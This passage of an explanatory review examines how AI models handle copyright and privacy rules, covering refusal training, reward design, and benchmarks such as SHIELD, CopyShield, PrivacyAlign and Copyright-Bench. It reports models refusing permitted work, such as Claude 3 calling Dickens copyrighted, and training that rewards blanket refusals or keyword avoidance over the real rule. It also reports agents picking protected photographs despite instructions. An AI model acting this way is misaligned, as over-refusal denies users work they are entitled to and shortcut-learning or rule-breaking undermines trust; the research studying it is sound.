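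Cohen concedes this too. If a model was trained on a novel and then recited a chapter, the defendant had access to the novel through the model, regardless of what another model might have done. But the objection concerns what happens in court after a copy appears. A method that makes copies rarer would still be useful, even if it gave the developer no defence for the remaining ones. Vyas and colleagues left open how far courts would accept their approach.

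Cohen suggests settling disputes by having experts check how often the copied work appeared in the model's training data. If it appeared too often, the company that provides the model would pay for the infringement. This avoids having to prove that the user was blameless, which even the user cannot do in general.

The practical problem of finding repeated expression is harder to solve. A program can find two identical copies of a song's lyrics, but a parody may borrow a song's structure and imagery without repeating a line. Deciding whether two items stem from the same protected work can take expert judgement, and a dataset of 20,000 items has about 200 million pairs to compare. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a major model from scratch is "hopeless".

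A developer could build a smaller golden dataset for fine-tuning, perhaps by commissioning new works or paying suppliers to record what each work draws on. The guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had already memorised a novel, the fine-tuned model might still reproduce it.

Even if every training work is licensed, developers still need to find expression that is repeated across works. Vyas and colleagues suggested that a carefully checked set of licensed and uncopyrighted works could produce a safe model. Cohen objects that a licensed adaptation can still lead a model to copy the original without permission. For example, a screenplay might borrow dialogue from a novel, and the film studio might license the screenplay for training when the novelist has agreed only to the film.

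### Facts that someone still has to know

All these methods reduce the provenance information a model needs when it answers, but the people who prepare the data still need some of it.

| Method | What someone has to know | What can happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on open text | Who holds the rights in each text, on what terms, and in which countries | The model memorises a protected text |
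| Splitting the data | Which texts share protected expression | Both models learn the same text |
| Differential privacy | Which items stem from the same protected work, and how likely the user is to copy without the model's help | The risk exceeds κ |
| Anchored Decoding | The status of everything in the safe model's training data | Both models recite the same passage |

Records of these facts are often incomplete. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was campaigning against a California bill that would require developers to list the registered works they train on. Joe Mullin of the foundation argued against the bill in Techdirt, noting that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works and that a software company can register its code without making it public. These gaps would also hinder a developer who wanted to exclude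 registered works from training. Kandpal and colleagues add that a rights holder may change a licence after a developer has collected the text. The developer would then have to retrain the model without that text or try to make the model unlearn it.

A limit that works for copyright may do little to protect personal information. Vyas and colleagues point out that copying a protected work usually takes a lot of text, while a few bits can reveal a private fact in any wording. Ten bits are enough to pick out one diagnosis from a list of 1,000, so a model with k = 10 could stay well within a copyright limit and still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

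These methods also don't control information that reaches the model after training. A model trained only on Victorian novels could still tell a client about Priya's operation if her manager's email was in the prompt.

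## What models learn when they are trained to refuse

A developer can also train a model to decide when to refuse. In *preference training*, a grader, either a person or another AI model, picks the better of two answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries several answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods teach the model to produce whatever the grader prefers. If the grader doesn't know whether a book is in copyright, the model may learn something other than the rule.

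### What graders can see

Graders usually judge from the text they are given. In the experiments on copyright notices, Naen Xu and colleagues gave an AI grader the source text, the user's request and the model's reply, and asked only whether the reply was a refusal. An irrelevant reply counted as an indirect refusal. This is a reasonable way to count refusals, but using the same verdicts as a reward would teach a model to refuse everything or change the subject.

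Human graders can know less than the model does. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 599 people on messages that AI agents wrote for users. The annotators read a short story, the user's instruction and two possible messages, then marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted anything the task needed. They didn't see the agent's stored memories or the emails and files it had retrieved, so they noticed omissions mostly when the other message included the missing detail.

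A grader who lacks the deciding fact must rely on clues, such as a famous title, a copyright notice or a request for exact words. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests. The model should refuse the 500 that ask for pages of modern bestsellers, answer the 480 that ask for summaries, and recite the text for the 20 that ask for pages of old books anyone may copy. A model that refuses every request for exact words gets 980 right without considering copyright, so only 20 examples distinguish that shortcut from the real rule.

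If the graders don't check publication dates and wrongly approve a refusal in 15 of those 20 cases, the model that refuses all requests for exact words scores 995, while one that follows the rule perfectly scores 985. More training on such labels would strengthen the model's tendency to refuse whenever a request asks for exact words. Adding more old books to the training set would help only if the graders also learned which books were free to copy.

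To find out which policy a model has learned, a tester needs cases where the two disagree:

| Request | A model that follows copyright status | A model that refuses requests for exact words |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me page one" of a new bestseller | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Give me page one" of a Dickens novel | Recites it | Refuses |
| The opening of a new bestseller, pasted without a question | Doesn't continue the text | May continue the text |
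| "Summarise" a new bestseller | Answers | Answers |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the policies. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that existing privacy and safety methods rely heavily on "sensitive pattern matching".

### Protected and free works in SHIELD

In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested both of the middle cases. They collected 50 books in copyright in most countries, 100 in the public domain in most countries, and 20 whose status differs between countries. They added the lyrics of 100 hit songs, all in copyright, and 100 popular English poems, all in the public domain. For each work, they tried a direct request, such as one for the first 100 words of a book, and a prompt containing only the work's first 50 words. The table gives refusal rates averaged over the two kinds of prompt.

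| Model | Protected books | Protected lyrics | Books with mixed status | Free books | Free poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 87% | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 58.5% | 40% | 2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 48% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 17% | 14.5% |

Claude 3 refused requests for text from public-domain books exactly as often as from copyrighted ones. When asked for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, it replied that this would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material", although Dickens published the novel in 1859. Claude 3 had almost certainly learned roughly when Dickens lived, so it probably failed to use that information.

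If refusing a request for a free book and not refusing a request for a protected one both count as errors, Claude 3's two error rates add up to 100%, the same total as for a model that ignores copyright status. GPT-4o's add up to 53%, and Gemini's add up to 117% because the only books it refused were free ones. These totals overstate the copying, since a model that doesn't refuse may still write something new. When GPT-4o continued the openings of protected books, its longest match with the original averaged under nine words.

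GPT-4o distinguished copyrighted from public-domain works, but its refusals also depended on how the request was phrased. It refused 98% of direct requests for copyrighted books and none of the prompts that contained only the opening words. The public-domain works were also easy to recognise, because they were famous and many were very old. A model could do well on them by treating any Victorian classic as public domain, but it could not use that rule to decide whether a forgotten novel from 1950 is still under copyright.

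No published study seems to have repeated this comparison on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest ones still refuse to recite Dickens. Some evidence suggests that the problem outlasted Claude 3. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes declined to repeat a Wikipedia text "due to its length and copyright policies". Wikipedia's text has an open licence, so the models were apparently reacting to the length of the text or the request for exact words.

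Models rarely refuse a prompt just because it mentions a book. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports that six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused in 0.07% of 40,800 tests using prompts about 400 books. Half of the books were restricted, for reasons other than copyright. The result is consistent with the idea that what the user wants done with a book matters more than its title, but the study didn't test copyright status.

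### New works

Refusal training is of limited use if it covers only the books in the training examples. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to protect five out-of-copyright books, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, as stand-ins for copyrighted ones. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it had memorised the books, then trained it on 800 pairs of answers. The preferred answer was a refusal for the 400 prompts that invited copying or a close retelling, and a short reply for the 400 factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is.

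They used direct preference optimisation, a method that increases the following margin for each pair:

margin = β × [log(new(preferred)/old(preferred)) − log(new(rejected)/old(rejected))]

"New" and "old" are the probabilities that the model gives an answer after and before this training, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Training can increase the margin by making the preferred answer more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both. Copyright status isn't in the formula, so it can affect training only through the choice of which answer to prefer.

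Before this training, the model reproduced an average of 26.3% of the original wording when given a passage to continue. Afterwards it reproduced 0.2%, but it got stuck repeating itself in 58% of its answers to factual questions. Mistral 7B did so in 10% to 14% of answers, so the damage depended heavily on the model.

The team also tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activity before the model answers and substitutes a refusal if it detects a request for protected text. To keep the classifier from flagging every long prompt, they included equally long passages from five other books as harmless examples. The classifier could still have learned other clues, since the prompts for retellings averaged 16 tokens, the harmless factual questions averaged 11, and the two were probably worded differently. In the test, the classifier blocked 84% of the prompts for retellings, and human reviewers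 found that it reduced the apparent copyright risk mainly by refusing broadly.

All the test passages came from the same five books, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work on other books. It also couldn't have taught the models to recognise copyright. *Dracula* and *Wuthering Heights* are both in the public domain, but *Dracula* was on the protected list and *Wuthering Heights* was among the harmless examples only because the team put them there. A fixed list is enough for comparing ways to suppress known books, but a developer who wanted to protect new novels would have to update the list and train again.

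Later training may also undo some of the protection. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) links fine-tuning to renewed word-for-word recall of copyrighted books.

### From exact words to style

A model can stop quoting a novel and still imitate its characters, plot and narrator. EU copyright law can treat such similarities as infringement even if no sentence matches. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) studied whether fine-tuning increases this imitation and whether *unlearning* (further training meant to make a model forget particular material) removes it.

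The researchers again used old works as stand-ins for protected books, this time by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, and had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on about 500 pairs of scene requests and matching passages. For unlearning, they selected about 130 pairs to forget and 350 to keep. Their method, negative preference optimisation, makes the unwanted answers less likely while limiting changes to the rest.

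An AI judge compared the models' stories with the originals on ten measures, using a framework called PSALM. The table gives the scores for the passages the models were meant to forget. A score of 1 means the story is nearly identical to the original. The first two columns are for the English model, and the ranges in the last column cover both languages.

| Similarity to the original | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
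|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | About 0.15–0.20, with no exact matches |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | About 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and setting | 0.21 | 0.99 | About 0.15–0.35 |

Unlearning suppressed literal recall and also sharply reduced similarity in style and content. Some stories still scored as very similar to the original, especially in their characters and setting. Scores for style and content also fell on the passages the model was supposed to keep, from nearly 1 to between 0.8 and 0.86.

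Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning produced imitation beyond word-for-word memorisation. The fine-tuned scores are weak evidence for this because the model was reciting the passages almost exactly, and an exact copy has the same style and plot as the original. To distinguish imitation from memorisation, the researchers would need to ask the model for scenes that were not in its training data.

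The similarity that remains after unlearning is also hard to interpret. The researchers prompted the original model with abstract themes, but prompted the fine-tuned and unlearned models with questions from the training data, which mentioned characters, settings or events from the books. A story about the same characters will somewhat resemble the source even if its writer has never read it, so some of the remaining similarity may come from the prompts rather than the model's memory. The scores don't establish infringement either, and Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still need to validate the connection between the two.

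### New dates, countries and languages

Copyright expires on a schedule, so a model can learn a date rule that works during training and fails soon afterwards. During 2025, an American work with the full 95-year term was protected if it was published in 1930 or later. A model trained that year could learn "refuse if the book is from 1930 or later" or "refuse if the book's 95-year term hasn't ended". Both rules would have given the same answer for every such book in 2025. They began to give different answers for books from 1930 on 1 January 2026, when the works of 1930 entered the American public domain, as Ohio State University Libraries' *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Domain* (2026) notes. The works of 1931 will follow on 1 January 2027.

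A model with the fixed cut-off would get worse as more books became free. No published experiment seems to have trained a model before such a change and tested it afterwards.

For other countries, the closest evidence comes from the 20 books in *SHIELD* whose copyright status varies by country. When asked directly for these books, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 5% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. Liu and colleagues didn't say which answer was right, because their prompts didn't include the user's location. With the web lookup they built as a defence, all five commercial models refused every request for these books, so users in countries where the books are out of copyright would have been wrongly refused every time.

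Training labels can encode one country's law without anyone intending it. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a collection of digitised volumes that includes works HathiTrust lists as "public domain in the United States", and warns that some may be protected elsewhere. If a developer used that status as a training label, a model could learn to recite those books to readers everywhere. To find out whether a model had learned more than American law, a tester would have to change only the user's country and check whether the answers changed correctly. No one seems to have published such a test of a model trained to refuse.

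In Scharrenberg and Sun's experiment, the same unlearning procedure worked about equally well in English and Dutch, although the Dutch model kept somewhat more of the books' settings. Because they trained a separate model in each language and applied unlearning to each, their results don't show whether a model that unlearns a book in English also stops imitating it in Dutch.

Most tests of refusals across languages have not examined rules that depend on provenance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), for example, includes a French request for ways to exploit loopholes in intellectual property law. A model can recognise the problem with that request from its wording, but it couldn't tell from the wording of a request for an undated French poem whether there was a problem.

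### New tasks involving private information

Researchers have tested generalisation more directly for privacy. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to share what a task requires and withhold the rest. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the details. GPT-4 helped to create 729 examples, each with a user's request, a set of personal details, and lists of required and restricted keywords. The team gave the details neutral names so that a heading such as "confidential" wouldn't reveal the answer. The reward for a correctly formatted response was:

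reward = share of required keywords included − share of restricted keywords included

For example, a message with three of four required keywords and one of two restricted ones scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. A message with all of the keywords or none of them scores 0, so a model can earn a high reward only by including required keywords and leaving out restricted ones.

On 73 new examples from the same source, the share of Mistral 7B's answers that included every required keyword and no restricted one rose from 24.5% to 73.4%. For Qwen2.5 14B, that share rose from 37.5% to 50%, but the share with all the required keywords fell from 67.2% to 64.1%.

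The team also tested the model on PrivacyLens, a benchmark with longer prompts and tasks that involve tools. Training reduced the share of Qwen2.5 14B's helpful answers that contained a leak from 51.2% to 34.4%. Prompting the untrained model to reason about who should receive the information reduced it only to 44.4%. Average helpfulness fell from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3 after training, a small loss relative to the reduction in leaks.

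These models may still have learned partly to avoid certain words rather than to protect privacy. If "operation" is a restricted keyword, a message that mentions Priya's "surgery" instead gets no penalty. Tamber and colleagues found contradictory signals in 37 of the 729 training examples. One hotel booking listed "250 attendees" as required under one heading and restricted under another. A program that only searches for the phrase can't tell which of the two entries the model's output refers to.

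Tamber and colleagues built PrivacyAlign to replace such lists with human judgements. It contains 1,350 pairs of messages, 200 of them reserved for testing. During training, an AI judge compares a model's new answers using people's notes on two earlier answers to the same request. The notes provide some of the human judgement that the AI judge would otherwise have to guess. When four commercial models judged the same messages, the notes raised their average agreement on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

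The table gives the results for three small models before and after training. PrivacyLens wasn't part of the training.

| Model | Leaks, PrivacyAlign | Omissions, PrivacyAlign | Leaks, PrivacyLens | Helpfulness, PrivacyLens (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.0% → 40.8% | 49.4% → 51.9% | 54.0% → 51.9% | 1.78 → 2.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6% → 41.2% | 41.2% → 48.8% | 57.4% → 55.0% | 1.90 → 2.34 |
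| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 56.1% → 28.6% | 53.4% → 51.2% | 49.3% → 38.3% | 1.91 → 2.06 |

All three models improved on the unseen benchmark, but the two Qwen models' leak rates fell by only about 2 percentage points there, compared with 22 and 33 points on PrivacyAlign. On CIMemories, the benchmark of remembered personal details, the models' leak rates fell by 1.4 to 8 points, and the models included more of the necessary details.

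Faulty labels may hide some of the improvement. In one PrivacyLens case, a user asks an agent to send a fertility clinic the details needed for a consultation, and the benchmark counts her available dates and her questions for the doctor as sensitive. A model that correctly sends them scores worse. Even so, the gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't expect the gains on familiar scenarios to carry over fully to unfamiliar ones.

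Training reduced usefulness more clearly when the reward gave little weight to omissions. Tamber and colleagues also trained a grader to imitate the annotators, but left omissions out of its training because the annotators had marked too few of them. With this grader, Nemotron's leak rate fell to 27.8%, but the share of its messages with an important omission rose from 53.4% to 62.4%. Qwen3 8B's share rose from 41.2% to 59.3%. When the team trained the same models with Lan and colleagues' keyword reward, leaks fell and omissions rose for all three. The annotators' limited view of the agent's material may have contributed to the rise in omissions with the grader, because they couldn't report omissions they had no way to notice.

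Another approach is to reward a model according to what the recipient can work out. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to negotiate without revealing a user's private facts, such as the highest rent she would accept. A second model, which had no access to those facts, tried to infer them from each reply, and the agent lost reward when the second model succeeded. Rephrasing a secret therefore didn't help unless it also made the secret harder to infer. Leakage per response fell by 31 to 44 percentage points for the 8-billion-weight models. The team varied the scenarios and wording to discourage shortcuts. Tests on mathematics and stories checked whether training had damaged the 4-billion-weight model's general abilities, but not whether it could keep other kinds of secret.

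### From reciting text to choosing images

A model that refuses to recite a novel may still use a protected photograph. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models available in December 2025 on building web pages, designing merchandise and preparing slides for investors. The models could choose from 100 public-domain photographs by the US National Park Service and 100 similar-looking ones from a commercial photo library. The copyright notice was in each file's metadata, which the models could read with a tool.

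The agents sometimes chose protected photographs even though every task had a suitable free one. When the request didn't mention copyright, they did so about as often as human participants without legal training. When the request included an instruction to respect intellectual property, the agents chose protected photographs substantially more often than the humans did. Open-weight models also chose them more often under time pressure and when users told them not to worry about licences.

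The last result is partly open to interpretation, because a user who says not to worry about licences might already have one. Hui and colleagues counted any use of a protected photograph as a violation, since the agents had no evidence of a licence. The results with reminders to respect copyright are better evidence of poor compliance, because the agents had a clear instruction and a way to find the missing fact. The study didn't train any models, so it can't show whether training on text refusals would improve their choice of images.

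### Other kinds of provenance fact

No published study seems to train a model on one kind of provenance rule and test it on another, such as training on copyright and testing on confidentiality. The two kinds have different warning signs. A request for a long, exact passage is a warning sign for copyright, whereas a five-word paraphrase can reveal a confidential forecast. A summary is usually a good alternative to reciting a novel, but a summary of a medical record may be as harmful as the record itself. A model that had learned to offer summaries instead of exact text could therefore do worse on confidential documents than one without that training.

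A more general lesson, such as checking who holds the rights or who may receive the information before answering, might carry over to other kinds of fact. A developer could teach it by training on several kinds of fact and rewarding the model for using the right source for each. Testing on a kind left out of training would show whether the model had learned to check or only a separate habit for each kind.

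### When the fact is missing

A model may get a new case wrong because it lacks a relevant fact, rather than because its training failed to generalise. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) found that ambiguous and missing context was a crucial barrier to good privacy decisions. They used models' explanations of their decisions to find what was unclear, then clarified it. This raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3% without any further training.

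The same comparison can help a developer decide what to fix. Suppose a model refuses to recite a 1950 novel whose copyright lapsed because nobody renewed it. If the model recites the novel once the prompt includes the result of a reliable renewal search, it lacked that fact, and the developer should provide a lookup. If it still refuses, the developer should look at the training examples and the graders' labels. Claude 3 refused to recite Dickens and would probably still refuse if the prompt included the publication date, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

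Training can't supply a fact that arose after it ended, such as a correction to a renewal record or a promise that Tom made to Priya this morning. The error bound given earlier still applies to two requests that differ only in such a fact. Training can still teach the model to search or ask before it answers, but to reward that properly, the grader needs access to what the search would have found.

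## Testing a model for compliance

Anyone who tests a model needs the true provenance facts, just as a grader does. Without them, a test can measure how often the model refuses but not how often it should. A sound test goes through these steps:

1. Write down the rule, with the country and date it applies to.
2. Establish the true fact about each item from a source independent of the model.
3. Include permitted cases that resemble the forbidden ones.
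4. Record whether the model had the fact, could have looked it up, or had no way to find it.
5. Run each request several times, because a model's answers vary.
6. Decide what each answer contains, then compare it with the answer key.
7. Report wrongful outputs and wrongful refusals separately, with the number of cases for each.

### Choosing cases and finding the facts

A tester has to get the provenance facts from outside the model. A model that misclassifies a public-domain novel as copyrighted will refuse to recite it, and will give the same wrong answer if the tester asks about the novel's copyright status. For books, a tester can use a library's copyright records. HathiTrust's *Unlock the Past* (2025) reports that when US copyright in works from 1929 ended, more than 76,000 items in one digital library became free in the United States, and 60,380 titles were also open to readers elsewhere.

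The answer key has to specify a country, because copyright status varies between countries. Jenkins and Boyle note in *Public Domain Day 2025* that *Gone with the Wind* is in copyright in the United States until 2032. Its author, Margaret Mitchell, died in 1949, so the novel has been in the public domain in the United Kingdom since 2020.

Specialists make mistakes too. Jenkins and Boyle listed two sound recordings from 1924 among the works that became free in 2025, then learned that the recordings had not come out until 1925. They also couldn't establish whether René Magritte's painting *The Treachery of Images* was "published" in the legal sense in 1929. If it was first published in 1933, it is protected until the end of 2028. A tester should mark such a work "unknown" and leave it out of the error rates.

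Permitted cases should be hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. A protected novel from 1935 should be paired with another 1935 novel whose copyright lapsed because nobody renewed it, since a Dickens novel would be too easy to tell apart. The tester should also vary what the user asks for. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own certainty, some models refused multiple-choice questions that involved looking up words, mostly on the grounds that they could not reproduce copyrighted text, even though a valid answer was just a letter from A to D. A test that only requests whole pages would miss such wrongful refusals.

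The fourth step separates a model that lacked a fact from one that didn't use it. In the photograph test by Hui and colleagues, agents could find each photograph's copyright notice in its metadata. The team reviewed 100 runs in which an agent chose a protected photograph. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it opened the metadata but then assumed that the user already had the rights, or lost track of which photographs were protected. The first group needed to learn to check and the second to act on what they had found, a difference that the final choices alone would not have revealed.

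Hui and colleagues also ran a version without the copyright metadata, and many models then chose protected photographs more often. Those choices are weak evidence of disregard for copyright, because the models had lost their only reliable way to identify the free photographs.

A tester should also work out how a model would score by guessing. Half of the 200 photographs were protected, so an agent picking at random would break the rule about 50% of the time. When the request didn't mention copyright, Llama 4 Scout chose protected photographs in about 50% of runs, no better than chance, and Claude 4.5 Opus in about 38%.

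A single accuracy figure can hide one kind of error. If the image benchmark by Naen Xu and colleagues combined its 50,000 requests with the team's 80 requests about material not in copyright, a model that refused everything would be 99.8% accurate. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when the documents they receive can't support an answer, avoids this by reporting false refusals and missed refusals separately.

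### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester holds the content fixed, changes the provenance fact or its label, and compares the model's answers. What the test measures depends on whether the model can observe the change.

Suppose a tester sends 200 requests twice. The user has permission to copy the text the first time but not the second, and nothing in the prompt reveals this. The model receives the same input both times, so its probability of refusing must be the same. If it refuses 120 of the permitted requests and 116 of the forbidden ones, the difference is due to chance. The wrongful-refusal rate is 60% and the wrongful-output rate is 42%, which add up to about 100%, as the earlier error bound requires.

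These pairs measure how often the model refuses such requests by default, here about 59% of the time, rather than how well it distinguishes the cases. They also help check the test itself. If the two halves differ by much more than chance would explain, the model must have received an unintended clue, perhaps from a file name.

Now suppose the tester marks each text "protected" in one version and "free to copy" in the other, with both labels true. The results for 200 pairs might be:

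| | Gives the "free" version | Refuses the "free" version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the "protected" version | 90 | 60 |
| Gives the "protected" version | 40 | 10 |

The model handled both versions correctly in 90 of the 200 pairs. It gave the protected version in 50 pairs (25%) and refused the free one in 70 (35%). Changing the label from "free" to "protected" raised the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, from 35% to 75%. In 100 pairs, the model responded the same way to both labels.

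The ten pairs in which the model got both versions wrong could be due to chance. If the labels had no effect, switches in both directions would be equally likely, and the chance of a split as uneven as 90 to 10 would be less than one in a trillion. This model clearly uses the labels, though not reliably.

A test with accurate labels measures whether a model uses them, but not whether it would notice a false one. To check this, the tester can label some protected texts "free to copy". If the model reproduces those texts, the outputs are wrongful, but the tester should report them separately because the model followed false information.

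The published tests of copyright notices make only part of this comparison. In the image benchmark, Claude 3.7 refused more often when a text carried a notice. But no version of the text was labeled as free to use, so the benchmark didn't test whether such a label would make Claude refuse less often.

The two requests in a pair also need the same wording. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to produce fallacious arguments about the same 80 claims, framing the task in seven ways. No model refused more than 0.6% of requests framed as coaching, but GPT-5.5 refused nearly all of those framed as political or manipulative. If a tester wrote "please share" in the permitted version and "please copy out" in the forbidden one, any difference in refusals might come from the verb.

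Testers sometimes want to show that a change makes no difference, for example that a model treats famous and obscure authors alike. A small measured difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. *DeflectBench* uses an *equivalence test*, which sets a margin in advance (here 5 percentage points) and checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Suppose a model switches its answer in 100 of 200 pairs, 50 each way. The measured difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the test can't establish equivalence within 5 points.

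### Errors in the answer key

The image benchmark's list of 100 protected books includes *Look Homeward, Angel* and *Peter Pan*. Naen Xu and colleagues state that all their sources are under American copyright, so a tester can check both books against American copyright terms.

*Look Homeward, Angel* entered the American public domain on 1 January 2025. The benchmark's news articles run to 19 March 2025, so the novel had been out of copyright there for at least 11 weeks when the team finished collecting texts.

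*Peter Pan* is harder to check because the list gives only a title. J. M. Barrie's novel *Peter and Wendy* was published in 1911 and has been in the American public domain since 1967, according to LLRX (2024), an online journal of legal research. The play premiered in 1904, but its script did not count as published until 1928, so it entered the public domain in 2024, according to Emory University. Smithsonian Magazine reports that later adaptations, including Disney's film, remain protected. The benchmark's entry is therefore correct only if the excerpt came from a later adaptation or from new material in a modern edition.

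The team probably included these books because it chose books that carried an original copyright notice, which can remain in a book after the copyright expires. None of the benchmark's four tasks infringes a copyright that has expired.

Each source appears in 200 of the 50,000 requests, so two books wrongly listed as protected affect 400 requests, or 0.8%. This hardly changes the score of a model that grants almost every request, but it matters for a careful model. If a model wrongly gives protected text in 0.2% of requests and correctly gives text from these two books every time, the benchmark would report a violation rate of 1%, five times the true rate. A model that also wrongly refused every request for the two books would score better despite making more mistakes.

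The benchmark of text prompts by Jialiang Xu and colleagues contains another kind of error. One of its 40 sources is a guide to the TensorFlow software library, whose original notice places the page under a Creative Commons licence "except as otherwise noted". The guide is in copyright, but the licence lets people copy it on certain terms. A model that read the notice and repeated the page might be complying with the licence, but the benchmark would still count a violation. The answer key should therefore record whether the rule allows the output, as well as whether the work is in copyright.

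Careful checking reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. An expert reviewed 180 random items from each of the two *RefusalBench* datasets and passed 93.1% in one and 88.3% in the other. If every failed item had the wrong answer recorded, a perfect model would be marked wrong on about 7% to 12% of items.

To find errors in the key, a tester can recheck the items where a good model's output differs from it. She should also recheck a random sample of the items where they match. Otherwise she will correct the errors that lower the model's score but miss those that raise it.

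### What a test with no violations can establish

A model that passes every trial may still break the rule in use. If its true rate of wrongful outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. The table applies this bound to a service that receives ten million requests like those in the test.

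| Trials with no wrongful output | 95% upper bound | Wrongful outputs still possible in ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Three hundred clean trials can't rule out 100,000 wrongful outputs, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. A total of 100,000 might be tolerable for old poems but would be alarming for medical records.

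Hui and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and prompt 240 times in each setting, so even zero violations would have left an upper bound of 1.2% on the true rate. Their human comparison had only 176 participants. If they were spread evenly over the 12 combinations of task and prompt, about 15 people did the web page task with a reminder to respect copyright. None of them chose a protected photograph, but zero violations among 15 people is compatible with a true rate of 18%, and Claude 4.5 Opus's rate on the same task was 10.8%. The difference on this task alone is therefore weak evidence that people are more careful than Claude.

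The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated requests about the same book usually aren't. The image benchmark, for example, has 50,000 requests but only 250 sources. If a model passed every request, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.006%. But if the model always treats a source the same way, the benchmark amounts to 250 trials, and the upper bound is 1.2%. The right figure is probably in between. Adding books would usually lower it more than rewording requests about the same ones.

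The bound also doesn't cover requests unlike those in the test. A model that never recites a novel when asked politely once may behave differently with a user who asks 20 times. If such users matter, the test has to include them.

### Measuring how much an answer copies

Researchers often look for wrongful outputs by measuring how much of an answer overlaps with the source. Both notice benchmarks use ROUGE, a family of overlap scores. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions.

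Suppose the source reads "The keeper lit the lamp before the storm reached the harbour", and a model writes "Ahead of the gale, the lighthouse man got his light burning." Each sentence has 11 words, and the longest sequence of words they share in order is "the … the", so the score is 2/11, or 18%. An exact quotation would score 100%. Yet many rules allow quoting one sentence, and a chapter paraphrased this closely throughout could infringe copyright.

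The image benchmark has the same problem. Gemini 2.0 averaged 94.5% on requests to extract a sentence. That score counts as near-total infringement on the benchmark, but a rule with a quotation limit might allow most of those answers.

Different overlap measures can also give the same answers very different scores. When Jialiang Xu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to repeat a text, its answers averaged 74% on ROUGE but only 14% on a measure of the longest common string. LLaMA-3 8B scored 85% and 65%. The team found that Mistral tended to paraphrase, which kept many of the words but broke up the long matches.

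For paraphrases, both teams used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. In the image benchmark, all 12 models averaged between 80% and 91% on paraphrasing requests, so the score did little to distinguish them. Any text with a similar meaning also scores well, so a permitted summary could get a high score.

A low overlap score may not mean that the model complied with the rule. Jialiang Xu and colleagues describe a model that was asked to repeat a passage and instead asked whether it came from a certain book. The reply scored under 20%, but the model had misunderstood the request. In another case, a model said it couldn't repeat the text and offered an "original story" instead, which scored above 80%. The team called this a false violation because the model hadn't done what the user asked. But with so much overlap, the story may well have been mostly a copy.

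A tester can use overlap scores to find likely copies, then measure the longest exact match and the share of the work that the answer reproduces. The tester can compare these figures directly with a quotation limit. People should also read a sample of the low-scoring answers to look for close paraphrases.

### How reliable AI judges are

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many researchers use software to identify refusals. The simplest method looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 such phrases with human judgements of 200 answers. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

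AI judges agree with human judgments more often than phrase matching does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. In the two notice benchmarks, GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones in 98% of 200 cases and 99% of 300.

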